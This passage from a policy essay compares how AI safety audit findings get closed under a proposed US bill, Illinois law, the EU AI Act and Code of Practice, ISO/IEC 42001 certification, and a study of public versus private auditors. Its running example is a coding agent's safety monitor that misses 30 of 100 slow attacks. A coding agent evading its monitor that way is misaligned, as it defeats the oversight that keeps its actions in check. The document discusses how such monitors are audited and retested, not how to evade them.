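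The bill's clearest rule on closure applies only to emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria, and must rule within 14 days on any application to lift it, giving written reasons. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, so a restriction could end without anyone having decided that the correction works.

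If the bill passes, it will probably displace Illinois's audit duty, because it bars states from enforcing new obligations on developers regarding outside audits. The word "new" leaves some room for argument about whether the bar covers laws already passed. Illinois also allows a designated federal law to replace its own if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent.

### The European Commission can examine a model itself

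The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It does not require these providers to hire an outside auditor, though its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as some medical devices, do involve outside assessment bodies.

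Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts who are independent of every AI provider, not only the one under examination. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, which is 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

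If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may also end the case by making them binding and declaring that it has no further grounds for action. A public body then closes the matter, but it may do so before the provider has made the repair, much as an American verifier might approve a plan. The Commission could reduce this danger by requiring an outside test as one of the commitments.

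The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies their decision that a model's systemic risks are acceptable and states when that justification would no longer hold. They also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

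The AI Office receives any available reports from outside evaluators along with the developer's justification, so an official can compare them. But these evaluators test the model rather than review the whole argument. The Code requires outside evaluation but sets no procedure for closing individual findings. If an evaluator reports that the monitor misses slow attacks, the developer must consider this when it judges the risk, but it doesn't have to record whether it repaired the fault, disputed the finding or accepted the remaining risk.

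### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. To be certified, a company must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them and have management approve the risks that remain. It must also audit itself, correct failures to meet the standard and review whether the corrections worked. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers, including requirements for auditors' competence, to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1.

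Certifiers therefore have a procedure for closing findings, but they look for failures in the management system. Suppose the coding agent's company requires engineers to test every monitor and a manager to sign the result. If the certifier finds a signed record showing that the monitor caught 70 of 100 slow attacks, the company has followed its procedure. If the signature were missing, the certifier could record a failure and close it once managers started signing, even though the monitor still missed 30 of the 100 attacks.

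The standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, because it has to suit hospitals and banks as well as frontier developers. A certifier can check that the company set a criterion and applied it, but not whether 70 out of 100 is enough to make serious damage unlikely, which depends on what the agent can reach and on the rest of the safety case.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sixteen months later, METR judged the evidence in one part of Anthropic's risk report inadequate. Both assessments can be correct, because certification does not assess whether a survey of 16 employees can rule out a dangerous ability. A developer may reasonably cite the certificate as evidence that it has a working process for recording and correcting faults, but it would need other evidence that the process had found the important faults.

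### When a public body should do the audit

Illinois leaves audits to private firms, while the EU gives the Commission power to conduct its own. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to look for a principle behind such choices. The regimes cover the certification of aircraft, radio devices and medical software; cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids; large online platforms; company accounts; and financial securities.

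An audit can be divided into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what they call criticality. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the developer's claims are expensive to check, or the auditor needs sensitive information. Across the nine regimes, public bodies were more involved where criticality was high and where a few companies dominated the market. For less critical audits, they would choose whoever already has the staff, expertise and access, or can acquire them most efficiently.

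Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle most governance and security checks, and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, several times as many as METR has.

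The study describes how industries divide the work, but it does not measure whether their audits succeed or establish what caused the division. Its measures are also rough. For example, its measure of how well an industry understands its risks is based partly on the length of the industry's ISO standards. Aviation is a less reassuring model than it seems, since the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The argument from criticality is still plausible without the rankings, because a private auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract is most dangerous where a mistake would harm people who had no say in choosing the auditor.

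Closing a finding belongs to the third step, judging evidence. A private auditor could close a finding about whether a company published its framework on time, because that is easy to check and not sensitive. Retesting the coding agent's monitor requires internal access and detailed knowledge of how to defeat the monitor, and a mistake could harm people outside the company. By the criteria of Stein and colleagues, a public body should be involved in deciding whether to close a finding that depends on this retest.

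A government without hundreds of specialists could still take the choice of tester away from the developer. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of private firms, each appointed to audits that match its expertise. Illinois could appoint firms this way for critical findings only and let developers choose the firm for the rest of the annual audit. The legislature would first have to amend SB 315, which currently has the developer retain the auditor.
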